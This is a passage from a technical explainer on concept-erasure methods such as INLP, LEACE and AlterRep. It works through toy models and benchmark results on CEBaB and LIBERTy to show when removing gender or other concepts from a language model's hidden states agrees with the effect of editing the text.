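Even at a single layer and position, the average can hide large differences between words. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's last layer, its accuracy on blanked-out conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

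### Linear and nonlinear removal

Linear erasure can leave a lot of information behind. Suppose the women's hidden states lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and the men's all lie near 0. The averages are equal, but a probe that squares each value separates the groups perfectly. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy to chance, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

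The layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot find. If linear removal has no effect, the model may still use the concept. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear removal may still be enough in practice, because much research suggests that neural networks encode concepts along linear directions.

Nonlinear methods try to make the groups' entire distributions the same, rather than just their averages. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a projection onto a chosen number of dimensions that minimizes a statistical distance between the distributions. On BERT's hidden states for biographies, they first applied a version of LEACE and then their own method, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions. A neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% that guessing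 achieves. But a new classifier's accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Such a large loss makes it harder to tell whether a change in output comes from removing gender or something else.

### Flipping the concept instead of removing it

An auditor can change the encoded value to a chosen one instead of deleting it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) developed AlterRep to do this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. AlterRep uses INLP to find the directions that encode a concept, then splits each hidden state into its components along those directions and a remainder. INLP would keep only the remainder, but AlterRep also keeps the components, reversing any that point away from the chosen value and multiplying them all by a constant *α*.

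In the earlier example, *h* = (2, 1) has a component of (1.2, 1.6) along *w*, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). Flipping with *α* = 1 subtracts the component once more and gives (−0.4, −2.2), the mirror image of the original state. The researchers used *α* = 4, which gives (−4, −7), a much larger change.

They tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between "is" and "are". In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb belongs to "skater", but a model that places it inside the relative clause might match it to "officers" and choose "are". They changed only the hidden state of the blanked-out verb, one layer at a time. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered that probability, which was only 8% to begin with, by at most 2 points. In sentences BERT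 had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points.

The effects appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could find the boundaries in every layer. Flipping random directions did not produce this pattern, and flipping the relevant directions made no significant difference when the nouns were both singular or both plural. We can predict from grammar which way each flip should change the answer, so these results are more informative than a drop in accuracy after removal, which many kinds of damage could cause.

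AlterRep adapts a removal method to flipping. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, instead derives both operations from the same construction. It gives each group its own reversible map to a shared distribution. Applying a woman's map to her hidden state removes gender, because the women's and men's states now have the same distribution. Applying the men's map in reverse then produces a male counterpart:

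removal: *h′* = *f*woman(*h*)

flipping: *h*man = *f*man⁻¹(*f*woman(*h*))

Suppose a hidden state is a single number that follows a bell curve in each group. The women's average is 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the men's is 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A woman's state of 6 is one standard deviation above her group's average, so removal maps it to 1. Its counterpart among the men is 4, which is also one standard deviation above average, so removal maps it to 1 too. Feder and colleagues wanted two texts that differ only in the concept to match in this way after removal.

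But perfect removal does not determine the right counterpart. If the men's map also reversed the order, so that a man one standard deviation below average went to 1, the erased distributions would be just as similar, but the woman's counterpart would be at 0 instead of 4. Saillenfest acknowledges that infinitely many maps remove a concept perfectly. To choose among them, he assumes that counterparts differ mainly by a shift from one group's average to the other's. This is plausible for many concepts in language models, but a successful removal does not confirm it. In practice, the method must also predict the group before it can choose a map, and a wrong prediction moves the hidden state in roughly the wrong direction.

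To check the counterparts, Saillenfest converted the flipped states for 628 short biographies back into text. The gender words matched the intended gender 85% of the time, compared with 65% for the better of two simpler methods. However, the texts shared much less wording with correctly edited biographies, scoring 33 out of 100 on a measure of overlap, against about 60 for the simpler methods. Saillenfest attributes the simpler methods' high scores to their changing too little, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden states of correctly edited biographies, converted back the same way, scored 79 and had the right gender words 98% of the time. In one example, flipping a man's gender also changed the university where he had earned his doctorate.

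## When should the two measurements agree, and when can they come apart?

The text-edit effect and the removal effect can differ even when an auditor measures both perfectly. A few invented models, far simpler than any real language model, show why. In each one, *g* is +1 for a woman's CV and −1 for a man's, and there are equal numbers of women and men unless stated otherwise. Maria has *g* = 1, and Martin, the man in the edited version of her CV, has *g* = −1.

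### Removal goes only part of the way

Suppose the hidden state is a single number *g*, which is 1 for a woman's CV and −1 for a man's, and the score equals *g*. Changing Maria's CV to describe Martin lowers the score by 2, from 1 to −1. LEACE replaces *g* with its average over all CVs, which is 0, so removal lowers Maria's score by only 1. Both results are correct, but they differ because removal moves *g* only halfway from the value for women to the value for men.

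Doubling the removal effect would fix this only when the groups are the same size. If 80% of the CVs came from women, the average of *g* would be 0.6. Maria would lose 0.4 and Martin would gain 1.6. The model and the text-edit effect would stay the same, but the removal effect would change because the auditor fitted LEACE to a different set of CVs.

Subtracting Martin's removal effect from Maria's does recover the text-edit effect, since −0.4 − 1.6 = −2. This works for any model in which the two texts, *x* and *x′*, have the same hidden state after removal:

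[*c*(*h′*(*x*)) − *c*(*h*(*x*))] − [*c*(*h′*(*x′*)) − *c*(*h*(*x′*))] = *c*(*h*(*x′*)) − *c*(*h*(*x*))

The terms with *h′* cancel, however complicated the later layers *c* are. But the calculation requires Martin's CV, and an auditor who has it can compare the two scores directly.

Another option is to change what the text edit compares. Abraham and colleagues point out that INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of changing a concept to "unknown", so the matching text edit removes any mention of the concept. In their restaurant reviews, changing the service from bad to good raised the rating predicted by a BERT classifier by 1.42 stars on average. Going from bad to unmentioned raised it by 0.89, and going from good to unmentioned lowered it by 0.45. Leaving the service unmentioned therefore gives a rating closer to that for good service than bad, so doubling either of the smaller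 effects would misestimate the effect of changing bad to good.

The auditor can also flip the concept in the hidden state instead of removing it. In the one-number model, AlterRep with *α* = 1 takes Maria from 1 to −1, just as the text edit does. In a related method, from *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) remove the concept's part of a hidden state and insert the corresponding part from a text with the desired value. This replacement often brought estimates closer to the effects of text edits.

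### Features that are correlated with the concept

Now suppose the hidden state has two numbers, (*g*, *e*), where *e* is the applicant's years of experience above or below the overall average. Women average half a year above it and men half a year below, so the average of *e* for each gender is 0.5*g*. The score equals *e*. Maria has two years more experience than the overall average, so her hidden state is (1, 2) and her score is 2.

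A local edit changes her state to (−1, 2). The score is still 2, so the text-edit effect is zero, which is right for a model that ignores gender.

LEACE gives a different result. The women's average state is (1, 0.5) and the men's is (−1, −0.5). LEACE moves Maria parallel to the line between these averages, to (0, 1.5). In general, it replaces *e* with *e* − 0.5*g*, so Maria loses 0.5 points and a man with the same experience gains 0.5. LEACE has to change the experience values because a linear probe could otherwise use them to help predict gender.

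After removal, the score depends on gender, although it did not before. A woman with two extra years of experience gets 1.5, and a man with the same experience gets 2.5. The proof by He and colleagues implies that any linear score will have such a side effect if its average still differs between the two values of a yes-or-no task label that is correlated with gender.

An idealized version of INLP does more damage. Its first probe uses only *g*, and deleting that direction moves Maria to (0, 2). But *e* still predicts gender, so the next probe uses it and INLP deletes it too. Maria ends up at (0, 0) and loses both points, as if the model had relied entirely on gender.

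In practice, the first probe might use other features besides *g*, even though *g* alone identifies every woman and man correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They proved that such a probe also uses a correlated feature if that feature separates the groups among the examples nearest the boundary. Suppose the first probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6). Deleting it moves Maria from (1, 2) to (−0.6, 0.8), and a man with the same experience from (−1, 2) to (−1.32, 1.76). Both scored 2 before the deletion, but Maria now scores 0.8 and the man 1.76. Kumar and colleagues show that later rounds cannot undo this mixing and that enough rounds can delete everything in the hidden state.

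Even methods that block linear probes perfectly can disagree with one another. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, were concerned that removing gender from a CV-screening model could damage what it knows about professions. Their method, SPLICE, removes the concept while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and a task label. If *e* has a variance of 1.5 and is itself the task label, three methods change Maria's score by different amounts:

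- A projection that deletes the direction between the group averages takes her to (−0.6, 1.2), so she loses 0.8.
- LEACE takes her to (0, 1.5), so she loses 0.5.
- SPLICE takes her to (0.6, 1.8), so she loses 0.2.

After each of these operations, both numbers in the hidden state are fixed multiples of *e* − 0.5*g*. A newly trained linear classifier could rescale them and make the same predictions in all three cases. Holstege and colleagues proved this in general for linear classifiers trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights). They also showed that predictions usually differ between methods when the original classifier is kept. So when an auditor tests an existing model, the measured effect of removal depends partly on the method used.

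### When is an encoding only about the concept?

These problems arise because removing everything that predicts gender also removes information other than gender. Guerner and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that produces only "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). One direction in its hidden states encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the first direction is the right way to remove number. But the second direction still reveals the number, because this model uses "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. A method that has to eliminate all information about number must therefore delete the identity of the verb too.

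They propose breaking the correlation before judging whether a subspace is the right one, by combining the part of one hidden state inside the subspace with the rest of another state chosen at random. For Maria's model, this means pairing the *g* of one applicant with the *e* of another. Experience then no longer predicts gender, so deleting *g* alone counts as complete removal. Maria's score doesn't change, which agrees with the local edit.

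Guerner and colleagues then require four properties:

- **Erasure:** the rest of the hidden state contains no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the subspace contains all the information about the concept.
- **Containment:** the subspace contains no other information about the next word.
- **Stability:** the rest of the hidden state keeps all the other information about the next word.

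Guerner and colleagues scored subspaces found by LEACE in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, for grammatical concepts and for the four aspects of restaurant reviews. The average scores, where 1 is ideal, were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. The subspaces therefore missed some of the concept information and included some other information. They could not tell whether the subspaces missed information because of correlated features or nonlinear encodings.

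### What causes the difference in experience?

The local edit did not change Maria's experience. Whether a propagated edit should change it depends on why women in these data have more experience than men.

Suppose gender causes the difference, perhaps because a training program admitted only women. Then *e* = 0.5*g* + *n*, where *n* is the part of an applicant's experience that does not depend on gender. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe how to calculate the counterfactual in three steps:

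1. Use what is known about Maria to infer *n*. Since 2 = 0.5 + *n*, *n* is 1.5.
2. Set *g* to −1.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on *g*. Martin's experience is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.

The propagated edit therefore lowers the score by 1. This equals the difference between LEACE's effects on the two groups, since LEACE lowers the score by 0.5 for women and raises it by 0.5 for men.

The match occurs because LEACE subtracts exactly what gender contributed to experience. Some methods for building fair predictors are designed to do the same. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) describes one for predicting law students' grades. The method fits separate regressions for entrance exam scores and earlier grades, then predicts from the residuals, the parts the regressions leave unexplained. For Maria, the residual is *e* − 0.5*g*, or 1.5.

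Now suppose a common cause produces the difference. Three-quarters of the women apply through a professional network and three-quarters of the men through a graduate fair. Network applicants average one year more experience than applicants overall, and fair applicants one year less. Women therefore again average 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 years above the overall average, and men 0.5 years below it. But changing Maria's gender would change neither her channel nor her experience, so the propagated edit has no effect. LEACE still takes 0.5 points from her, because it uses only averages and covariances, and the covariance between gender and experience is the same as before.

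Kusner and colleagues would also judge the unmodified model differently in the two situations. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would stay the same when the protected attribute and everything it causes were changed. A score based on experience is fair in this sense when a common cause produces the gap, but not when gender produces it. The two situations cannot be told apart by measuring the removal effect.

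Varying the score's formula shows the pattern more generally. Each entry below is the change in Maria's score, starting from (1, 2):

| Score | Local edit | Propagated edit, gender causes the gap | Propagated edit, common cause | LEACE | Idealized INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| *e* | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| *e* + 0.5*g* | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| *e* − 0.5*g* | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 |

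In every row, twice the LEACE effect equals the propagated effect when gender causes the gap. The proof in *LEACE* implies that the groups have equal average linear scores after removal, so the difference between their shifts must equal the gap between their average scores before removal. For a linear score, LEACE gives the same result as comparing the groups' averages, and so it also cannot distinguish an effect of gender from the effect of a common cause.

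The last row of the table shows a model that penalizes women just enough to cancel their greater average experience. Changing Maria to Martin while keeping the experience the same raises the score by 1. LEACE changes nothing, because the average scores for women and men were already equal.

A removal method could instead protect experience as a control concept, as CausaLM is designed to do. If it succeeded, Maria would move to (0, 2), and the effect on the score *e* would be zero, the same as with the local edit. Feder and colleagues argue that INLP tends to overestimate effects because it lacks such controls. But protecting experience would be a mistake for an auditor who wants to include the effect of the women-only training program, because the result would be zero, while the propagated edit gives −1.

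### Information that removal misses

So far, removal has mostly exaggerated the effect of gender because it changed something else as well. Removal can also miss the encoding that the model uses.

Suppose the hidden state is (*u*, *v*), where *u* is +1 or −1 at random, independently of gender, and *v* = *ug*, with *g* = 1 for women and −1 for men. Women's states are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The later layers multiply the two numbers, so the score is *uv* = *u*²*g* = *g*. A text edit that changes Maria's gender changes the sign of *v* but not *u*, so her score falls from 1 to −1.

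The average state is (0, 0) for both women and men, so LEACE has nothing to subtract and INLP finds no direction to delete. The removal effect is therefore zero, even though the score depends only on gender.

A nonlinear method could find gender in this example if it examined *u* and *v* together. It would find nothing in *v* alone, which is +1 for half the women and half the men. If the model stored *u* at one token and *v* at another, even perfectly removing gender from each token separately would change nothing, and a later layer could still recover gender by combining the two numbers. He et al. give a similar example, in which a representation contains no information about a sensitive attribute by itself but completely determines the attribute when combined with the task label.

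The model may also have a second copy of the concept that removal does not reach. Suppose two tokens each store *g* and the score is the average of the two copies. A text edit changes both copies and lowers Maria's score by 2. Removing gender from both tokens lowers the score by 1, but removing it from only one lowers the score by 0.5. If the later layers use the second copy only when the first is missing, removing the first has no effect on the score.

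### Effects that cancel in an average

The remaining source of disagreement is how the auditor summarizes the results. Suppose changing a concept raises the probability of an interview by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half. The average effect is 0, but the average size of the effect is 0.2. If an auditor reports the first number for text edits and the second for changes to the hidden states, the tests will appear to disagree even if they gave identical results for every applicant.

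This mistake is easy to make. Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute" causal concept effect that averages over texts before taking absolute values, so it would be 0 here. But their error measure for it takes the absolute value of a method's estimate for each text before averaging, so a method that estimated every effect perfectly would have an error of 0.2. They did not use this measure in their experiments, which compared effects text by text.

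LEACE's effects can also cancel out. It moves individual hidden states but keeps their average the same, so it cannot change the average of a linear score on the data used to fit it. In the model whose score is *g*, women's scores fall by 1 point, men's rise by 1, and the average removal effect is 0. The TReATE formula would also give 0. The auditor should report the effects on women and men separately, or average the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs.

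### Conditions for agreement

These examples suggest five conditions under which the two tests should agree. The last column shows whether removing the concept from hidden states usually overestimates or underestimates the size of the text-edit effect when a condition fails.

| Condition | How it can fail | Error in the removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests make the same contrast | The text edit goes from woman to man, but removal stops between them | Usually too small (1 instead of 2) |
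| Both tests treat features influenced by the concept in the same way | The text edit keeps experience fixed, but removal changes it | Usually too large (0.5 instead of 0) |
| | The text edit changes experience too, but removal protects it | Usually too small (0 instead of 1) |
| The removed encoding contains the whole concept and nothing else | Removal also deletes experience | Usually too large (2 instead of 0) |
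| | The model combines *u* and *v* in a way that linear erasure cannot detect | Too small (0 instead of 2) |
| Later layers have no other route to the concept | Another token or layer contains a copy | Too small (0.5 instead of 1, even with the same contrast) |
| Both tests average in the same way | The auditor averages signed text-edit effects but absolute removal effects | Too large (0.2 instead of 0) |
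| | The auditor averages signed removal effects over both groups | Too small (0 instead of 2) |

Removal can hide a concept's effect instead of exaggerating it if removal also deletes a second feature that pushes the score in the opposite direction. LEACE did this with the score *e* − 0.5*g*.

Errors can also cancel, so agreement between the tests does not prove that the conditions hold. With the score *e* + 0.5*g*, the local edit and LEACE both lower Maria's score by 1. LEACE lowers it by 0.5 by removing half of the direct difference between a woman and a man, and by another 0.5 by reducing her experience. If women's average lead in experience were two years instead of one, LEACE would lower her score by 1.5, while the local edit would still lower it by 1.

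## How far apart were the two measurements when both were taken?

Researchers have run both tests on the same models in three studies. Each time, they treated the text-edit effect as the correct answer and checked how closely the effect of removal matched it. The edited texts came from templates in the 2021 study, from crowdworkers in the 2022 study, and from a language model following a set of equations in the 2026 study.

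### Moods in templated sentences

Feder and colleagues needed texts in which they could change only a person's gender or race, so they expanded an existing collection into 33,738 sentences built from 42 templates. Each sentence is about a named person and an emotion. In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", replacing "Sara" and "she" with "Dan" and "he" changes the gender, and replacing "Sara" with "Nia" changes the race. A classifier built on BERT then predicted the mood, such as joy, anger, fear or sadness.

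They made three versions of the data for each concept. In the balanced version, they chose names at random, so gender and race had almost no correlation with mood. In the other two, they assigned names to raise the correlation to about 0.07 ("gentle") and 0.24 ("aggressive"), which made the concept useful to the classifier.

The table compares the text-edit effect with three estimates of it. When the researchers used adversarial forgetting to remove gender, they used race as the control concept, and vice versa. The last column compares the average predictions for the two groups without any intervention. Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the moods, so 0.10 means that 5 percentage points of probability moved from some moods to others.

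| Concept | Data | Text edit | Adversarial forgetting | INLP | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

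Sampling error is too small to explain most of the gaps between the first three columns of results. The exception is the gap between 0.345 and 0.332 for race in the aggressive data, where the confidence intervals overlap.

In balanced data, changing the race in a sentence had almost no effect on the predicted mood, but removing race with INLP changed the predictions 42 times as much. INLP's estimates also barely tracked what the classifier had learned. Between the balanced and aggressive versions, the text-edit effect of race grew by 0.331, while INLP's estimate grew by only 0.059. By INLP's estimates, race mattered more than gender in all three versions, but by the text edits, gender mattered at least four times as much as race in the balanced and gentle versions.

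Estimates from adversarial forgetting were always within 0.039 of the text-edit effect, and they ranked the effects of gender and race correctly each time. They were least reliable for small effects. For race in balanced data, the estimate was three times the text-edit effect, perhaps because the method compares two separately trained classifiers, whose predictions would differ somewhat even if neither used race.

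### Why was INLP so far off?

Feder and colleagues blame the lack of a control concept, without which removing race may also remove information about gender.

Losing gender information along with race is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the balanced data, changing the gender in a sentence moved the predictions by only 0.086, so even erasing gender completely would probably not produce a change of 0.591. INLP probably also deleted information about the mood itself, which the classifier needs most. Part of the change may also come from comparing two different classifiers, since the researchers ran INLP with its default settings and classification algorithm.

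Another of their experiments suggests that adding control concepts beyond the first makes little difference. They removed the topic most typical of film reviews from a classifier that predicts whether a review is positive. With a second related topic as an extra control, the estimated effect fell from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced data and barely changed in the aggressive data (0.605 and 0.607). They had no edited reviews to check these estimates against, because changing a review's topic means rewriting it.

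### Comparing a flip with a removal

The text edits changed the people described from women to men, while removal took gender out of the hidden states. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation. They could not write text edits that removed gender because English sentences about a person usually reveal the person's gender through words such as "he" and "her".

If removal worked perfectly, the sentences about Sara and Dan would have the same hidden state afterward. With the classifier unchanged, their predictions before removal could differ by no more than the sum of the two removal effects. The removal effect, averaged over both sentences, would therefore be at least half the text-edit effect, or 0.043 for gender in the balanced data. It could be much larger if the classifier gave similar answers for women and men but a very different one when gender was missing. The definitions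 give no reason to expect the removal effect to equal the text-edit effect of 0.086, so the closeness of the two measurements is an empirical finding about this classifier and this data.

The researchers could make the contrasts match for one other concept, adjectives in product and film reviews. The text edit deleted every adjective, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table", and adversarial forgetting removed the information about which words were adjectives. The text-edit effects were 0.397, 0.376 and 0.634 in the three versions of the data, and the removal effects were 0.385, 0.351 and 0.603. The removal effects were at most 7% too low, compared with errors of 15% to 45% for gender. But the absolute errors were about as large as those for gender and race, so this is only weak evidence that matching the contrast helped.

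### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Templates make exact edits easy, but few people write in templates. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, the collection of 15,089 original and edited restaurant reviews, from real reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers made each edit to meet a goal, such as making the service bad or removing any sign of what the reviewer thought of it. Five people then labeled each aspect of every text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. The majority label matched the editor's goal in 99% of cases.

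The researchers trained BERT and three other models to predict the star rating. They used only one text from each group of related edits, so the models could not learn an edit's effect by seeing the same review before and after it. They then tested how well various methods could predict an edit's effect on a model's output without seeing the edited text.

An effect here is a list of five changes, one for the probability of each star rating. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of one star by 0.2 and raises that of five stars by 0.2, and a method predicts changes of 0.4 instead. The predicted effect has the same direction as the true one, so the cosine distance between them is 0. (Unrelated directions score 1 and opposite ones 2.) But its length is 0.57 rather than 0.28, so the size error is 0.28. A third measure, the ordinary distance between the two lists, reflects both kinds of error.

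The baseline was to look up a similar review. To predict what would happen if the service in a review became good, it used classifiers to label the aspects of the original reviews, picked one with good service and the same labels for food, noise and ambiance, and compared the model's outputs for the two. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
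| Looking up a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Difference between groups | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial forgetting (CausaLM) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The baseline beat almost every method. INLP tied with it for best on direction but did worse than random predictions on size, where adversarial forgetting did about as well as random predictions. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which score a concept's importance, did no better than random predictions on direction.

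The benchmark put INLP and adversarial forgetting at a disadvantage. Each aspect can be good, bad or not mentioned, so there are six possible changes. Removal can estimate the effects of only the two that end in "not mentioned", but the benchmark scored both methods on all six. The baseline also had access to which change the editor had made, but the two methods did not.

Removal gives the same estimate whether an edit changes the food from bad to good or from bad to not mentioned, which helps to explain why INLP did better on direction than on size. The first edit raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars and the second raised it by 1.00, so even a perfect removal method would get the direction roughly right for both but the size wrong for at least one. If the original review doesn't mention the food, there is nothing to remove, and the method cannot predict whether the editor will add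 praise or a complaint.

But the handicap was the same for every model, and INLP's direction error still varied widely. It was 0.59 for BERT and 0.58 for RoBERTa, a similar model, but 0.74 for an older type of neural network and 1.00, no better than random, for GPT-2. Some of these failures must come from how INLP worked on a particular model's hidden states.

The results also complicate the explanation that INLP fails for lack of a control concept. Adversarial forgetting used a control concept (the most correlated other aspect), but INLP did better on direction and slightly better on the combined measure. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP benefited from working directly on the original model, while adversarial forgetting trains a new one.

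### Edits written by a language model

The baseline's success suggested that a good estimate needs a text close to the edited one. Gat and colleagues therefore had a language model write that text. They used a diagram of which concepts influence which to decide what the model should keep fixed. The prompt could also list concepts that the change might affect, so the model could adjust them.

They tested this on all 24 possible changes in CEBaB (six for each of four aspects) and five models, including two large language models that had not been trained on the task. The written edits gave better estimates than any method of looking up existing reviews, but looking up a match could be up to 1,000 times faster than generating the texts. Averaging over several edits or several matches improved every method tested.

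They also proposed a minimum standard for explanations, called order-faithfulness. If a method ranks the effect of one change above that of another, the true effect of the first change must also be larger. A hiring audit that ranked gender above experience would fail if experience had the larger effect on the model.

They proved that methods using approximate edited texts always meet the standard, while any method that uses only correlations in the observed data can fail it. The proof assumes that the edited texts produce the same average output as the texts a real intervention would have produced. A language model's edits may not meet this condition, and CEBaB is a limited check because its reference texts are also edits of existing reviews.

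### Symptoms generated from equations

One of the three datasets in LIBERTy consists of posts like those on a medical forum, which Toker and colleagues generated from equations, as they did the CVs. A model has to tell whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Each post describes some of seven symptoms, which can be absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). The disease influences every symptom, and light sensitivity and nasal congestion also influence headache:

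headache = 0.7 (if migraine) or 0.4 (if sinusitis) + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × congestion + random variation

The result is rounded to 0, 1 or 2. For a patient with migraine, strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a random variation of 0.3, the sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a strong headache.

The researchers work out what the post would have been without light sensitivity by setting light sensitivity to 0, keeping the disease and the random variation the same, and recalculating. The sum is now 1.0, so the headache becomes mild. GPT-4o then writes a new post from the new list of symptoms, using the same template and the same invented details about the writer's job, hobby and family. The researchers call this propagated edit a structural counterfactual. Because they generated the original post, they know the random variation exactly and don't have to infer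 it.

They tested methods on 932 pairs of posts. Their error score is the average of the three measures from CEBaB. They also adapted order-faithfulness to individual texts. Suppose that making the fever strong raises the probability of influenza by 0.3, while making the weakness strong raises it by 0.1. A method is correct if it also gives the fever the larger increase. The order-faithfulness score is the share of such comparisons that the method gets right, so guessing would score about 0.5.

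| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching on predicted symptom probabilities | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted symptom labels | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a pretrained encoder | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

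Matching again uses existing texts, here up to three similar posts that have the desired symptom value. The most successful version measured similarity using the hidden states of a DeBERTa model trained to predict the disease. Part of its advantage may come from that model's resemblance to one of the models under test. Averaged over all three datasets, its error was 0.16 in explaining another DeBERTa model trained on the same task, but 0.48 in explaining GPT-4o.

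LEACE did about as well as the written edits on error and better on order, although both did worse than guessing on order. The comparison is not quite even, because LEACE needs access to hidden states. Its scores therefore average over three small models that the researchers trained themselves, while the other scores also include Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

LEACE did better at identifying which symptoms mattered most overall. Light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness had the largest effects on the DeBERTa model. The top three symptoms from LEACE and from the written edits both included light sensitivity and dizziness.

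### Is removal ill-defined for gender?

Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the medical posts. They argue that removing a symptom has a clear meaning, because a patient can lack that symptom. They call erasure ill-defined for gender, because changing an applicant's gender in a CV replaces one value with another, and neither value means "no gender".

The LEACE formula works just as well for gender as for fever, since it needs only labels and hidden states. But there is no text that shows what the result should be for gender, whereas for a symptom, a post that doesn't mention it can serve as the comparison.

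Even for symptoms, this comparison doesn't quite match what LEACE does. LEACE moves the average hidden state of posts with a strong fever to the average of all posts, many of which also describe a fever, rather than to the average of posts without one. The benchmark also includes changes such as mild to strong. Removal gives the same estimate for that change as for mild to absent, so removal cannot rank the two.

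The common-cause problem from the simple models of experience and gender also arises here. Migraine makes both dizziness and light sensitivity more likely, so when LEACE removes light sensitivity, it may also remove some of the information in the hidden states about dizziness and about migraine itself, which the model has to predict. This would tend to make LEACE's estimates too large.

### Why did written edits fail here?

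The written edits had been the best method on CEBaB, but matching beat them on all three LIBERTy datasets. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts. People wrote CEBaB's by making small changes to short reviews, and a language model asked to edit a review does much the same. A good score on CEBaB may show that the model edits the way people do. LIBERTy's reference texts follow from equations that the editing model was not given. Matching has an advantage here because the posts it finds come from the same process as the reference texts.

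In the medical data, though, the main reason cannot be that the editor doesn't know the equations. Only light sensitivity and congestion affect another symptom. For the other five symptoms, only one entry in the list should change, and an editor can get that right without knowing any equation. Yet the written edits had a larger error on the medical posts (0.67) than on the CVs (0.52) or on interviews with nurses about workplace violence (0.47), even though the concepts in the CVs and interviews influence one another much more.

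The more likely explanation is how the posts were written. GPT-4o wrote each reference post from scratch using a list of symptoms, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro revised the existing post. The two texts could describe the same symptoms but differ in how prominently or explicitly they do so. The small models had also learned the task from posts written by GPT-4o, so Gemini's wording may have affected them.

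### Is the text-edit effect a fair yardstick?

All three studies judge removal by how well it predicts the effect of a text edit. A poor prediction can mean that the method removed the wrong information, or that it removed the right information but measured something other than the edit's effect. In the one-number model where the score equals *g*, LEACE works as it should, but a benchmark with a correct answer of −2 would count its answer of −1 as half the correct size.

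Comparisons that use the same standard can help separate these possibilities. INLP and adversarial forgetting were tested on the same edited sentences about race, so the difference between 0.591 and 0.046 must come from the methods and the classifiers used with them. The same reasoning applies to INLP's different results for BERT and GPT-2. It doesn't apply to the size errors on CEBaB, because even perfect removal would have produced some of them.

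The reference measurements have errors of their own. In CEBaB, 176 pairs of edits started from the same review and had the same goal. The majority ratings of the two edits usually differed by no more than one star, but they were not always equal. In LIBERTy, rewriting a post can change more than the symptom. In one example, the researchers removed slight weakness from a post by a psychiatric technician, and the new version also gained a sentence about how fulfilling she finds her work. Readers still found such pairs convincing as versions of one post, rating them 4.62 out of 5 on average. But the extra sentence may change a model's output, and the benchmark would count that change as an effect of weakness.

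A fairer test would score removal only on edits that change an aspect's label to "not mentioned". CEBaB contains thousands of pairs in which one text mentions an aspect and the other does not. Even this test would be imperfect, because leaving an aspect out of the text can itself affect a model's prediction. If a review of an expensive restaurant doesn't mention the food, the model may predict a lower rating, but removing food quality from the hidden state need not have the same effect.

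Abraham and colleagues define individual, average and absolute versions of the causal concept effect. All three measure how the model's output would change if the dining experience had been different. They don't measure whether the later layers use an encoding of food quality that a probe has found, so a method could fail on CEBaB and still correctly show whether those layers use the encoding.

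## Does a change after removal show that the model used the concept?

If removing gender from the hidden states changes Maria's score, the natural conclusion is that the model used her gender. Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing to support this kind of conclusion. They removed a property from the hidden states and checked whether the model got worse at its task.

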